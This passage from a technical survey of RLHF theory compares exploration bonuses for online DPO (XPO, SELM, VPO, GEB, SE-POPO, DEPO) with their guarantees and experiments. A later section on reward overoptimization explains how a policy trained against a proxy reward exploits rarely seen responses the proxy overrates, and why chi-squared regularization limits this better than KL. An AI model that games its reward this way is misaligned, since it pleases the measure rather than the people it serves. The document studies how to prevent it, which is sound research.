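The condition also makes J* easy to compute. For the policy π_r that is optimal under r, the quantity r − β log(π_r/π_ref) has the same value for every response, so its average over π_cal's responses equals J*(r). The reward part of that average is zero by construction, which leaves

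J*(r) = −β E_cal[log(π_r / π_ref)].

Substituting this into the objective gives the DPO loss plus αβ · E_cal[log π], up to a constant. If π_cal is the reference policy, the added term is XPO's bonus with α scaled differently. If π_cal is another policy, the bonus pushes the learner away from that policy's responses instead. Cen and colleagues use the same term with the opposite sign for offline training.

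*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines the optimistic term as the reward of the learner's response minus the reward of a reference response to the same prompt, so the arbitrary offset cancels. With a KL penalty added, the derivation again gives the DPO loss plus αβ · E_ref[log π].

Zhang and colleagues also derive the bonus's gradient. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the bonus pushes down each response's probability with a weight of π_ref/π. A response half as likely as under the reference policy gets a weight of 2, and one twice as likely gets a weight of 1/2. Because this ratio encodes the implicit reward, the push is strongest on responses whose implicit reward is already low.

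Plain DPO already shifts probability to unseen responses, good or bad, and Zhang and colleagues argue that the bonus makes this exploration less indiscriminate. They prove that the bonus lowers the probability of responses from the policy that minimizes implicit reward subject to a KL penalty. But their proof shows that this policy is always the reference policy. The theorem therefore restates what the bonus does, and gives no reason to expect probability to move toward the better unseen responses, a shift that has to come from the labels.

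The three methods also have different guarantees. VPO's applies when the reward is a linear function of fixed features, and its bound on total shortfall contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.01, that factor is e¹⁰². SELM's bound, which the second version of the SELM paper adapts from Xie and colleagues, grows exponentially with the largest value of |log(π/π_ref)|, which is 37.5 in the two-response problem. Both bounds are far too large to be useful in the case where passive exploration fails, even though the algorithms use nearly the same loss as XPO. VPO also differs in sampling both responses from the current policy, a design that Xie and colleagues warn about.

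### First results from 2024

The first preprint of XPO included a small experiment on Llama-3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. Xie and colleagues started from a version that had only had supervised fine-tuning and ran three iterations. In each iteration, a preference model labeled a large batch of response pairs. They compared the result with iterative DPO, using the same prompts and the same number of responses.

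After the third iteration, XPO scored 29.35 on AlpacaEval 2 and iterative DPO scored 27.33. The benchmark measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, adjusted for length. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests also graded by an AI judge, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. XPO also kept more of the model's ability on grade-school math, scoring 76.0% against 72.9%. But Xie and colleagues caution that the chat scores can vary by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds. The gains of 2.0 and 2.3 points are smaller than that, so they could be due to chance.

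The experiment also departed from the theory. It drew both responses in each pair from the current policy, although the theorem requires one from a separate source, and it applied the bonus to every response in the preference data instead of to reference samples. The bonus's weight was 0.00001 in the first iteration, half that in the second, and zero in the third, so any benefit in the final model must have come through the data that the earlier policies generated. At the start of training with β = 0.1, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each response's log-probability has magnitude 0.05, which is 5,000 times that of the first-iteration bonus. The bonus could still have some effect, because it lowers the log-probabilities of both responses, while DPO raises one and lowers the other. The ICLR version omits the experiment and describes the paper's focus as purely theoretical.

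SELM and VPO both fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons. SELM also fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The labels came from PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores, with the bonus method first and iterative DPO second.

| Method and model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
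|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B | 22.1 / 23.3 | 24.7 / 23.7 | 29.4 / 27.3 |
| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 31.1 / 30.9 | 33.5 / 33.9 | 34.7 / 33.2 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | 20.5 / 20.5 | 21.8 / 22.1 | 24.3 / 22.2 |
| VPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.5 / 20.5 | 21.8 / 22.1 | 22.2 / 22.2 |

XPO and SELM finish 1.5 to 2.1 points ahead of iterative DPO after showing little or no consistent advantage in the first two iterations. One would expect this if exploration hurts early scores and helps later ones, but a difference of this size in one or a few runs is weak support for it. VPO, by contrast, leads only in the first iteration. Cen and colleagues report that VPO beats DPO based on each method's best score, 22.53 for VPO and 22.19 for DPO. They took their DPO scores from Zhang and colleagues' paper, so the two Zephyr rows share one baseline.

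SELM's practical version also differs from its theory. For each prompt, the current model writes one new response, and PairRM ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset. Training then uses the best and worst of the three. After each iteration, the newly trained model becomes the reference policy, so the bonus discourages responses that the latest model tends to write, instead of those the original model tended to write. Zhang and colleagues found that too large an α made SELM less effective, while α = 0.0001 made the Zephyr model behave much like one trained with iterative DPO. They still used 0.0001 for Llama.

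On 2,000 held-out prompts, a larger bonus coefficient α moved the Zephyr model's responses toward higher PairRM scores in the second iteration. Because PairRM also supplied the training labels, this shows that the method finds responses PairRM scores highly, but not that those responses are better. In another test, the bonus-trained model gave higher probability than the DPO model to both the chosen and the rejected responses in held-out UltraFeedback data, which other language models had written. At least some of the probability that the bonus moved away from the model's usual responses therefore went to familiar kinds of answers rather than new ones.

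Cen and colleagues saw the downside of exploration more directly in a summarization test, where a small PaLM 2 model from Google learned from a larger one's judgments. The bonus made the model's win rate over its starting point fluctuate more during training, especially with a larger α. By the end, the optimistic versions won more comparisons against online DPO than they lost, and the larger α did better. In a simulated problem with ten responses, optimism likewise increased the total shortfall slightly over the first 100 rounds but reduced it in the long run.

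## Whether the bonuses work and when they are needed

In the 2024 experiments, models trained with an optimistic bonus scored at most about two points higher than those trained with iterative DPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Of two theoretical papers from 2025, one proves that a common form of the bonus has no effect on the policy, and the other proves that a learner can do well without a bonus. Neither settles whether the bonuses work or are needed, because the first proof does not cover the losses that XPO, SELM and VPO use, and the second paper's guarantee is useful only when β is fairly large.

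### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that, under the KL penalty, VPO's objective leads to the same set of policies as training with no bonus. This objective is the loss on the comparisons minus κ times J*(r), the highest attainable score under the reward r.

The proof is short. As in the DPO derivation, any reward function can be written as

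r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x),

where π is the best policy for that reward and c is an offset that no comparison can reveal. Li and colleagues set c to zero. Then exp(r/β) equals π/π_ref, and its average over the reference policy's responses is the sum of π's probabilities, which is 1. Since J* is β times the logarithm of that average, it is zero for every policy. Only the DPO loss remains.

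Other penalties can make the bonus counterproductive. Li and colleagues consider penalties of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], where f is convex and KL is the case f(u) = u log u. Under forward KL, which averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference policy's responses, the bonus becomes E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], up to a constant factor. This is XPO's term with the sign reversed, and it is highest when π equals π_ref. Their intuition is that the penalty inside J* keeps the best policy close to π_ref, so the easiest way to raise J* is to raise the rewards of responses that π_ref already generates often.

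They extend the claim to chi-squared, where f(u) = (u − 1)², but the proof fails there because they find the point where the bonus is flat without checking whether it is a maximum. The chi-squared bonus is proportional to E_ref[(π/π_ref)²] − 1, which is lowest at π_ref, so it pushes the policy away from the reference.

### Fixing the offset restores the bonus

The lemma depends on the freedom to choose c. With no restriction on the offset, J* has no upper limit. Capping the rewards does not help, because J* is then largest when every response has the maximum reward, and the best policy for equal rewards is π_ref.

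VPO avoids the problem by requiring rewards to average zero over a calibration policy's responses, so J* differs between policies. In the earlier two-response example with β = 0.25, both candidate policies have a J* of 0 under the lemma's convention. Fixing the common response's reward at zero instead gives them J* values of 0.11 and 0.86, so the bonus favors the second.

The same fix works for the other divergence penalties. If rewards must average zero over the reference policy's responses, the reference policy scores zero because it incurs no penalty. The best attainable score is therefore at least zero, and it equals zero only when π_ref is the best policy. Maximizing J* pushes the policy away from π_ref under any of these divergences.

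The lemma does not apply to SELM or XPO either, because both derivations fix the offset. Li and colleagues accept in an appendix that the implemented losses remain effective. They object that these adaptations cannot extend beyond KL, and that VPO in practice replaces the calibration policy with rejected responses, whose rewards need not average zero. But the zero-average condition restricts only the reward function, and a developer can shift any reward function so that it averages zero over any chosen set of responses, including rejected ones.

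### The corrected bonus and its results

Li and colleagues propose a test for whether a bonus B is optimistic. Let π_s be the mixture of policies that generated the data so far. The bonus passes if

∂/∂π_s(y | x) [∂B/∂π(y | x)] < 0.

The inner derivative is the gain from making a response slightly more likely. The condition requires this gain to be larger for responses that past policies rarely generated. In practice, Li and colleagues substitute π_ref for π_s. XPO's term meets the condition because the inner derivative of −E_ref[log π] is −π_ref/π, which falls as π_ref rises. However, the condition doesn't take labels into account, so a response that π_ref rarely generates counts as unexplored even if many labelers have compared it.

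Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is

B = β E_ref[u · f′(u) − f(u)],

where u can be any function that decreases as π(y | x) increases and stays above a limit set by the divergence. Under KL, this reduces to the reference policy's average of u, apart from constants. Li and colleagues test u = 2 − π, u = 1/π and u = 1 + arctanh(1 − π). Choosing u = 1 − log π gives the term in XPO and SELM. Under KL, then, the correction produces close relatives of the existing bonuses, all of which lower the probability of the reference policy's usual responses.

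Some of these formulas do not suit long responses if implemented exactly as written. At an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, a 400-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient of −π is then practically zero, and 1/π exceeds the range of 32-bit numbers. A working implementation needs some rescaling, such as a per-token average.

Li and colleagues trained two models for three iterations, using a reward model instead of labelers. The table shows the percentage of held-out comparisons that each trained model won against its starting point, under the KL penalty.

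| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB (three versions) | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The older bonuses beat iterative DPO in only three of six comparisons, while GEB beat it in all six. Li and colleagues repeated the runs five times to check GEB's result. GEB's average gain under the KL penalty was 2.1 to 3.1 points for Mistral and 1.0 to 1.7 for Llama. Across all models and penalties, 13 of 18 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, with no correction for the number of tests. The repeats did not include XPO, SELM or VPO, so GEB's lead over those methods is based on single runs.

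It is less clear that exploration produced the gain. Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, whose probability the DPO loss already lowers. When they applied it to all responses, the Mistral gain under KL fell from 1.3–2.6 points to 1.1–1.4. GEB shifted sampling toward responses that are unlikely under π_ref, but a standard measure of word-level diversity barely changed.

A mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues gives better evidence. They started with 17,000 problems, removed the 5,000 that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, solved within two attempts, and trained on the rest, with a program checking the answers. On OlympiadBench, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts was 57.8% with DPO and 64.6% to 65.8% with GEB. On AIME 2025, it was 23.2% with DPO and 28.2% to 29.5% with GEB, a difference of about two of the contest's 30 problems. Exploration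 should help most on problems like these, where good answers exist but the reference model seldom produces them.

### Learning without a bonus

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* studies a learner with no bonus. In each round it fits a reward function to the labels and computes the best policy for that estimate. It then asks for a comparison between one response from that policy and one from π_ref. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal satisfies

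e^(−1/β) ≤ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ e^(1/β).

This follows from the closed-form solution, because exp(r/β) and Z both lie between 1 and e^(1/β). If the best policy produces a response almost every time, the reference policy must produce it with probability at least about e^(−1/β), so sampling from the reference policy will eventually produce it.

The KL penalty also makes small errors cheap. Without it, a tiny error in the rewards can switch the best policy from one response to another. With it, a small error changes the policy only slightly, and the loss in score grows with the square of the error. These squared errors shrink fast enough for the total shortfall over T rounds, called regret, to grow as log T. Earlier guarantees for learning from general preferences grew as √T. For Bradley-Terry labels, the proof gives

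regret ≤ (4/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

N is the number of candidate reward functions, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The eluder dimension, d, measures how often a new comparison can be surprising given the earlier ones.

The offline version needs neither optimism nor pessimism. The number of comparisons it needs grows as 1/ε, with the same factor of e^(2/β + 1), and the data only have to cover the reference policy's responses.

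Optimism can remove this factor. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to each response's estimated reward, and compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The method's regret also grows as log T, and following the steps of the proof under KL regularization gives a bound of about (43/β) · d · log(NT/δ). The table compares the factors that multiply d · log(NT/δ) in the two bounds, and shows how long online DPO can fail in Xie and colleagues' two-response problem.

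| β | Online DPO can fail for | Greedy factor | Optimistic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 1 round | 80 | 43 |
| 0.1 | 2 rounds | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 430 |
| 0.05 | 6 rounds | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 870 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 rounds | 8 × 10⁸⁹ | 4,300 |

At β = 1, the bonus hardly matters. At β = 0.1, the greedy guarantee is already uninformative in practice. A greedy learner can lose at most 2 points per round, and the bound is no tighter than that for at least the first 26 billion comparisons. The guarantee does not contradict the failure of passive exploration at β = 0.01, because that failure lasts 134,000 rounds and the logarithmic bound becomes informative only long afterwards. Neither theorem predicts what a greedy learner will do in the many rounds between those points.

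The greedy paper leaves open whether the exponential factor is necessary, but the two-response problem implies that some exponential factor is. Until a labeler sees the better response, a greedy learner that stays at the reference policy loses at least 1/8 point per round. Its regret therefore reaches e^(1/(8β))/16 with a probability that does not vanish as β shrinks. The true exponent could still be much smaller than 2/β, which would make greedy learning safe at lower values of β than the bound suggests.

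The simulations in the greedy paper cannot settle this. They use a linear reward model with six possible responses and values of β between 1/3 and 1. With these settings, no optimal policy can make a response more than 20 times as likely as the reference policy does, so a greedy learner has little trouble finding good responses. The greedy learner performed about as well as the optimistic learners, with slightly higher regret. Wu and colleagues also found greedy sampling competitive in a linear simulation with ten responses.

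The best learner in their simulation used no uncertainty estimate either. It samples more often where a small error in the reward would change the policy most. Under KL regularization, it does this by drawing both responses from the current policy in some rounds. In the other rounds, it draws one response from a version of the policy tilted toward high estimated rewards and the other from a version tilted toward low ones. Wu and colleagues prove that the learner's shortfall eventually shrinks as 1/T.

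Language model training may well use the small values of β where these results diverge. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 and 0.02 as the best values for InstructGPT. But whether these values are small depends on the range of the rewards, and a language model's ability to generalize could make good responses easier to find than these theorems assume.

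### When a bonus leads to the wrong comparisons

An optimistic bonus can also make learning worse. Li and Yan construct a problem with three responses, where a₀ has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. The reference policy produces each response a third of the time, so a learner that kept sampling from it would soon find a₀. They run VPO with a calibration policy that mostly produces a₀.

With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include a₀. VPO's bonus favors responses that might be much better than the calibration policy's, so it assigns a₀ the lowest possible reward and at least one of the others the highest. The next policy almost never writes a₀. Labelers keep comparing the two bad responses with each other, and those labels carry no information about a₀. With a probability of at least 16%, VPO stays at least half a point below the best score for up to

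½ · exp(r_max/β)

rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The result holds for every positive bonus weight. It does require a calibration policy that writes the best response more than half the time, so using rejected responses for calibration, as VPO does in practice, probably makes this failure less likely.

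One remedy is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that labelers make the comparison the bonus is about. XPO's theorem assumes this setup, with the reference policy as the calibration policy. But if the reference policy is poor, its responses lose nearly every comparison, and the labels no longer distinguish good responses from excellent ones.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this to the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve. Dividing an error in a predicted preference by the slope of the curve gives the corresponding error in the reward gap. When two responses are equally good, the slope is 0.25, so an error of one percentage point corresponds to a reward error of 0.04. At a gap of 3 points the reward error is about 0.22, and at a gap of 5 points it is about 1.5. The reward error grows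 exponentially with the gap, which is why XPO's guarantee depends exponentially on the reward range.

Li and Yan prove that this problem does occur with sampling schemes like XPO's. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 8 and 10, and the reference policy produces the worst one 99.98% of the time. Both good responses beat the worst one almost every time, so their labels look the same. With probability at least 1/64, the learner fails to distinguish them for 10,000 rounds. The theorem only guarantees a shortfall of at least 0.01, but when β is small, a learner that divides its responses evenly between the two good responses loses about one point.

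### Comparing good responses with each other

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by improving the opponent, the policy that generates the second response in each comparison. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, divides training into intervals and keeps the opponent fixed within each one. The bonus is the predicted probability that the learner's response will beat the opponent's. The policy learned in one interval becomes the opponent in the next.

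Their main lemma covers a response y that is at most one point better than the opponent's response y′. If y* is the best response, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 R_max · [P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)].

A learner that does nearly as well as y* against such an opponent therefore also has close to the best reward, with a conversion factor that grows only linearly with the reward range R_max. If y is more than one point better than y′, the lemma does not apply, but the next opponent will be stronger, and improvements of a full point can happen only about R_max times. The number of comparisons therefore grows polynomially with R_max, which answers a question Xie and colleagues left open.

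Li and Yan update the opponent in every round, comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They also calibrate the bonus against the current policy. For a single prompt with A possible responses, their regret grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in A, r_max and log T, and by κ^β. In their notation, κ is the largest factor by which the reference policy favors a response that people clearly consider worse. With κ = 1,000,000 and β = 0.1, the factor κ^β is only about 4. The regret grows roughly as √T when β is close to zero and as T^(2/3) when β = 1.

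Li and Yan conjecture that removing every exponential factor requires a slower rate than √T. Wu and colleagues' logarithmic bound doesn't contradict this, because it fixes the reward range at 1, which hides any exponential dependence on that range. Li and Yan's bound treats every response as separate. For a language model, A would be the number of possible texts, so the bound has no direct use without some way to generalize between them.

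### A bonus based on recorded comparisons

The bonuses in XPO, SELM and VPO contain no measure of which responses labelers have compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a policy can therefore abandon a type of response after a few unfavorable labels, and then rarely generate it again. Their method, DEPO, adds an uncertainty radius computed from past comparisons:

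b = γ √(ψᵀH⁻¹ψ).

This is the confidence ellipsoid from reward modeling, applied to ψ, the difference between two responses' embeddings. H is again the matrix built from the recorded pairs, and γ sets the scale. The bonus is the predicted probability that the policy's response beats the sampler's, computed after adding b to the reward gap. In theory, the policy can increase its bonus by writing responses unlike those in past comparisons.

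The guarantee still depends heavily on the reward range. The theoretical radius is inversely proportional to the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest possible reward gap, which gives a factor of about 22 for a gap of 3 and 22,000 for a gap of 10. Zhang and colleagues also define a condition that requires every policy pair the algorithm can reach to produce, on average, comparisons that cover all directions of the embedding space. This condition assumes much of what exploration is supposed to achieve. In the two-response problem at β = 0.01, only about 1 in 134,000 pairs sampled from the starting policy contains two different responses.

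The practical version loses the link between uncertainty and exploration. To avoid extra sampling, Zhang and colleagues compute the bonus on recorded pairs, adding

α · σ(β log(π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)) + b)

to the objective for each recorded sampler response y′. The policy cannot change b for a pair that is already in the data, so b affects only the slope of this term. The sigmoid is steepest at zero. For a response that the policy and π_ref write equally often, raising b from 0 to 2 cuts the slope from 0.25 to 0.10, so greater uncertainty weakens the push. The formula as published also raises the probability of the sampler's response, whereas the bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO lower it. Zhang and colleagues also rescale b in each round by the median radius of past pairs, which keeps its typical size constant instead of letting it shrink as labels accumulate. They report consistent improvements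 over other exploration methods, but improvements from this loss are not evidence that seeking uncertain responses caused them.

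## Why KL regularization fails to stop overoptimization and what chi-squared regularization changes

Exploration bonuses rely on labelers to catch mistakes in the next round, but offline training collects no new labels. If the reward estimate overrates a response that the data barely cover, the policy produces that response more often and the error goes uncorrected. The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, but in experiments since 2022, policies trained with it have still overoptimized. Huang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the penalty, which grows too slowly as responses get rarer. Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds one term to the function inside the DPO loss.

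### Measuring overoptimization

Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of true quality throughout training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 comparisons, the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimized a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

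They optimized the policy in two ways: with PPO, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. Under the first formula, the whole gain disappears once the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under the second, this happens at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

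Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not change it.

Gao and colleagues found that at any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with and without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so a given KL limit allows less optimization with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n.

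DPO also overoptimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted the models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues saw DPO's win rate rise for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then fall on every model they tried. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version of the model.

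Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a policy learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K, its expected gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data part of the bound has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and a policy knows nothing about the others, so at best it picks the highest of 2M random draws. The maximum of normally distributed draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

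Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. The theory leaves out generalization, because it assumes that a label on one response gives no information about any other. It also leaves out active exploration, because it assumes that the compared pairs are chosen without knowledge of the rewards.

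The ceiling applies to every offline method, including χPO, but a method can also do worse than its data allow. Aouad and colleagues reach their ceiling, up to a constant factor, in a construction where they choose both the compared pairs and the starting policy. Huang and colleagues study what goes wrong when the starting policy rarely produces some of the responses.

### Why the KL penalty is too weak

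Random noise in the proxy can explain why the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why it later falls. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the true reward rises whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall needs another explanation, such as errors with a different distribution.

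The proxy may badly overrate a few rare responses. If a policy always writes the same response, and that response has probability p under the reference policy, its KL divergence is log(1/p) and its penalty is β log(1/p). If the largest errors grow faster than log(1/p) as responses get rarer, some response is overrated by more than its penalty, however large β is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues for this reason that KL regularization does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, meaning errors whose extreme values are relatively common.

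The problem that Huang and colleagues identify occurs even when rewards are bounded. Suppose the estimated reward gap between two responses has a root-mean-square error of ε, averaged over pairs sampled from the reference policy. If the first response comes from a new policy π instead, each error counts π/π_ref times as much. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) · ε = √C · ε.

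The chi-squared divergence of π from π_ref is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The coverage coefficient C equals one plus twice this divergence, so limiting the divergence limits how much the error can grow when the policy changes. Limiting the KL divergence does not give the same protection. The table shows both divergences for a policy that always writes one response.

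| Reference probability of the response | KL divergence | C | Largest factor on the reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Between the first row and the last, the KL penalty triples while the possible error grows a hundredfold. C and the number of samples needed to see the response once both grow ten-thousandfold. With β = 0.01, the penalty for always writing the one-in-a-million response is only 0.14, so an overestimate of 0.2 would outweigh it.

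### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add a chi-squared penalty of the same weight:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β · χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

The derivation follows the same steps as DPO's. Write z for the ratio π/π_ref. Both penalties have the form E_ref[f(z)], with f(z) = z log z for KL and f(z) = ½(z − 1)² for chi-squared. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the reward minus β times the derivative of f must be the same for every response. The derivatives are log z + 1 and z − 1, which add up to z + log z. The reward is therefore

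r(x, y) = β · φ(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt, with φ(z) = z + log z.

The last term cancels in a comparison between two responses, as it does in DPO. The χPO loss is

L = −E[log σ(β φ(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β φ(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))].

Replacing φ(z) with log z gives DPO. The published algorithm also clips the difference inside σ to the interval [−2R, 2R], where R is the range of the true reward.

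The KL term remains because the derivation fails without it. The derivative of the chi-squared penalty stays finite as a response's probability approaches zero, so the best policy may give a poor response a probability of exactly zero. Lowering that response's reward further would not change the policy, so the reward can't be recovered from the probability. The KL term's derivative contains a logarithm that goes to minus infinity at zero, which keeps every probability positive. Any weight on the KL term above 0 and up to 1 gives almost the same guarantee.

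The extra term greatly limits how far the policy can move toward any single response. Two responses' rewards differ by at most R, so their values of φ differ by at most R/β. The ratios average 1 over the reference policy's responses, so the smallest ratio is at most 1, and φ(1) = 1. The largest ratio therefore satisfies

z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β, and so z ≤ 1 + R/β.

The KL penalty alone allows ratios up to exp(R/β), as in the analysis of greedy sampling. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for DPO. At β = 0.01, it is 101 for χPO and about 3 × 10⁴³ for DPO.

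In the earlier example, the rare response has a reference probability of 1% and scores 2 points higher. With β = 0.25 and only the KL penalty, the optimal policy produces that response 97% of the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 7%, which loses most of the available gain if the rare response really is better. Reaching 97% with both penalties would require lowering β to about 0.02.

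Because the ratio covers a whole response, the limit is strict for long ones. In a 400-token response, a ratio of 11 allows the average log-probability per token to rise by only 0.006. The limit also keeps the policy's KL divergence below log(1 + R/β), which is 2.4 when R = 1 and β = 0.1. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9, and with R still at 1, β would have to be below about 0.003 for a policy to reach that.

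Developers can apply the same penalty in ordinary RLHF by subtracting β · π/π_ref from each response's score instead of β · log(π/π_ref). Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a version that caps the penalty so that a few enormous ratios don't dominate an average computed from samples.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem for χPO concerns J(π), the true average reward without any penalty. Suppose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the compared responses came from the reference policy, and the policy set Π contains the best policy under the combined penalty. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

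J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + β · C(π*) + V² e^(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / (βn)

for every policy π* at once. Here n is the number of comparisons, and V is the largest gap between two implicit rewards that any policy in Π can assign.

The bound depends on C(π*) but not on the coverage of other policies, which theorists call a single-policy guarantee. The developer doesn't have to name π* in advance, and the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The reference policy is one of these, with C = 1, so given enough data and a suitable β, training should not make the model much worse than it was before. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, which depends on the largest C in the policy set.

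The proof depends on the chi-squared penalty growing faster than the error it has to offset. χPO's policy maximizes its own implicit reward minus the two penalties, so it can beat a sound policy only if its overestimate exceeds its penalty. The overestimate is at most about ε√C, and the chi-squared penalty is βC/2, apart from a constant. The difference is at most ε²/(2β) for any C. If the policy always writes one response, the KL penalty is only β log C, and ε√C − β log C keeps growing with C until it reaches the limit set by the range of the rewards.

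A larger β reduces the harm from overestimates but also keeps the policy from moving to good responses, which is the source of the term β · C(π*). The best β is proportional to 1/√(n · C(π*)), so the developer would need to know how well the data cover the policy worth matching. Without that knowledge, a standard choice of β still works, but the number of comparisons needed grows with C² instead of C, which is 94 times as many for a policy with C = 94. Huang and colleagues prove that some single value of β achieves the better rate against every policy at once, but say it is unclear how to find it from data. In practice, a developer would have to try several values and evaluate the resulting models with new labels.

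The bound describes how the shortfall scales, but it is far too loose to use for planning. If R = 1 and there are only two candidate policies, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.1 against a policy with C = 2, with 95% confidence, would take about 750 million comparisons under the constants that Huang and colleagues give. As with XPO, the number of comparisons grows with e^(4R).

The guarantee also doesn't help with good responses that the data barely cover. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) analyzes how χPO falls short in a problem with three responses, where only one of N comparisons involves the third. A single noisy label is then the only direct evidence about that response. Pessimism cannot supply the missing information, which would have to come from more comparisons.

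### Four responses and ten comparisons

Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO and χPO start from the same mistaken reward estimate. The problem has one prompt and n comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. Response a₀ is decent and common. Responses a₁ and a₂ are both rare, and one is excellent while the other is bad, but the learner isn't told which. Response a₃ is bad and fairly common.

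With n = 10, the reference policy writes each rare response 5% of the time. The chance that none of the 20 sampled responses is a₁ or a₂ is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The labels then don't show which of the two is better, and the reward estimate may favor the wrong one. The table shows what happens when it does, with β = 0.1.

| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
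| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 5% | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
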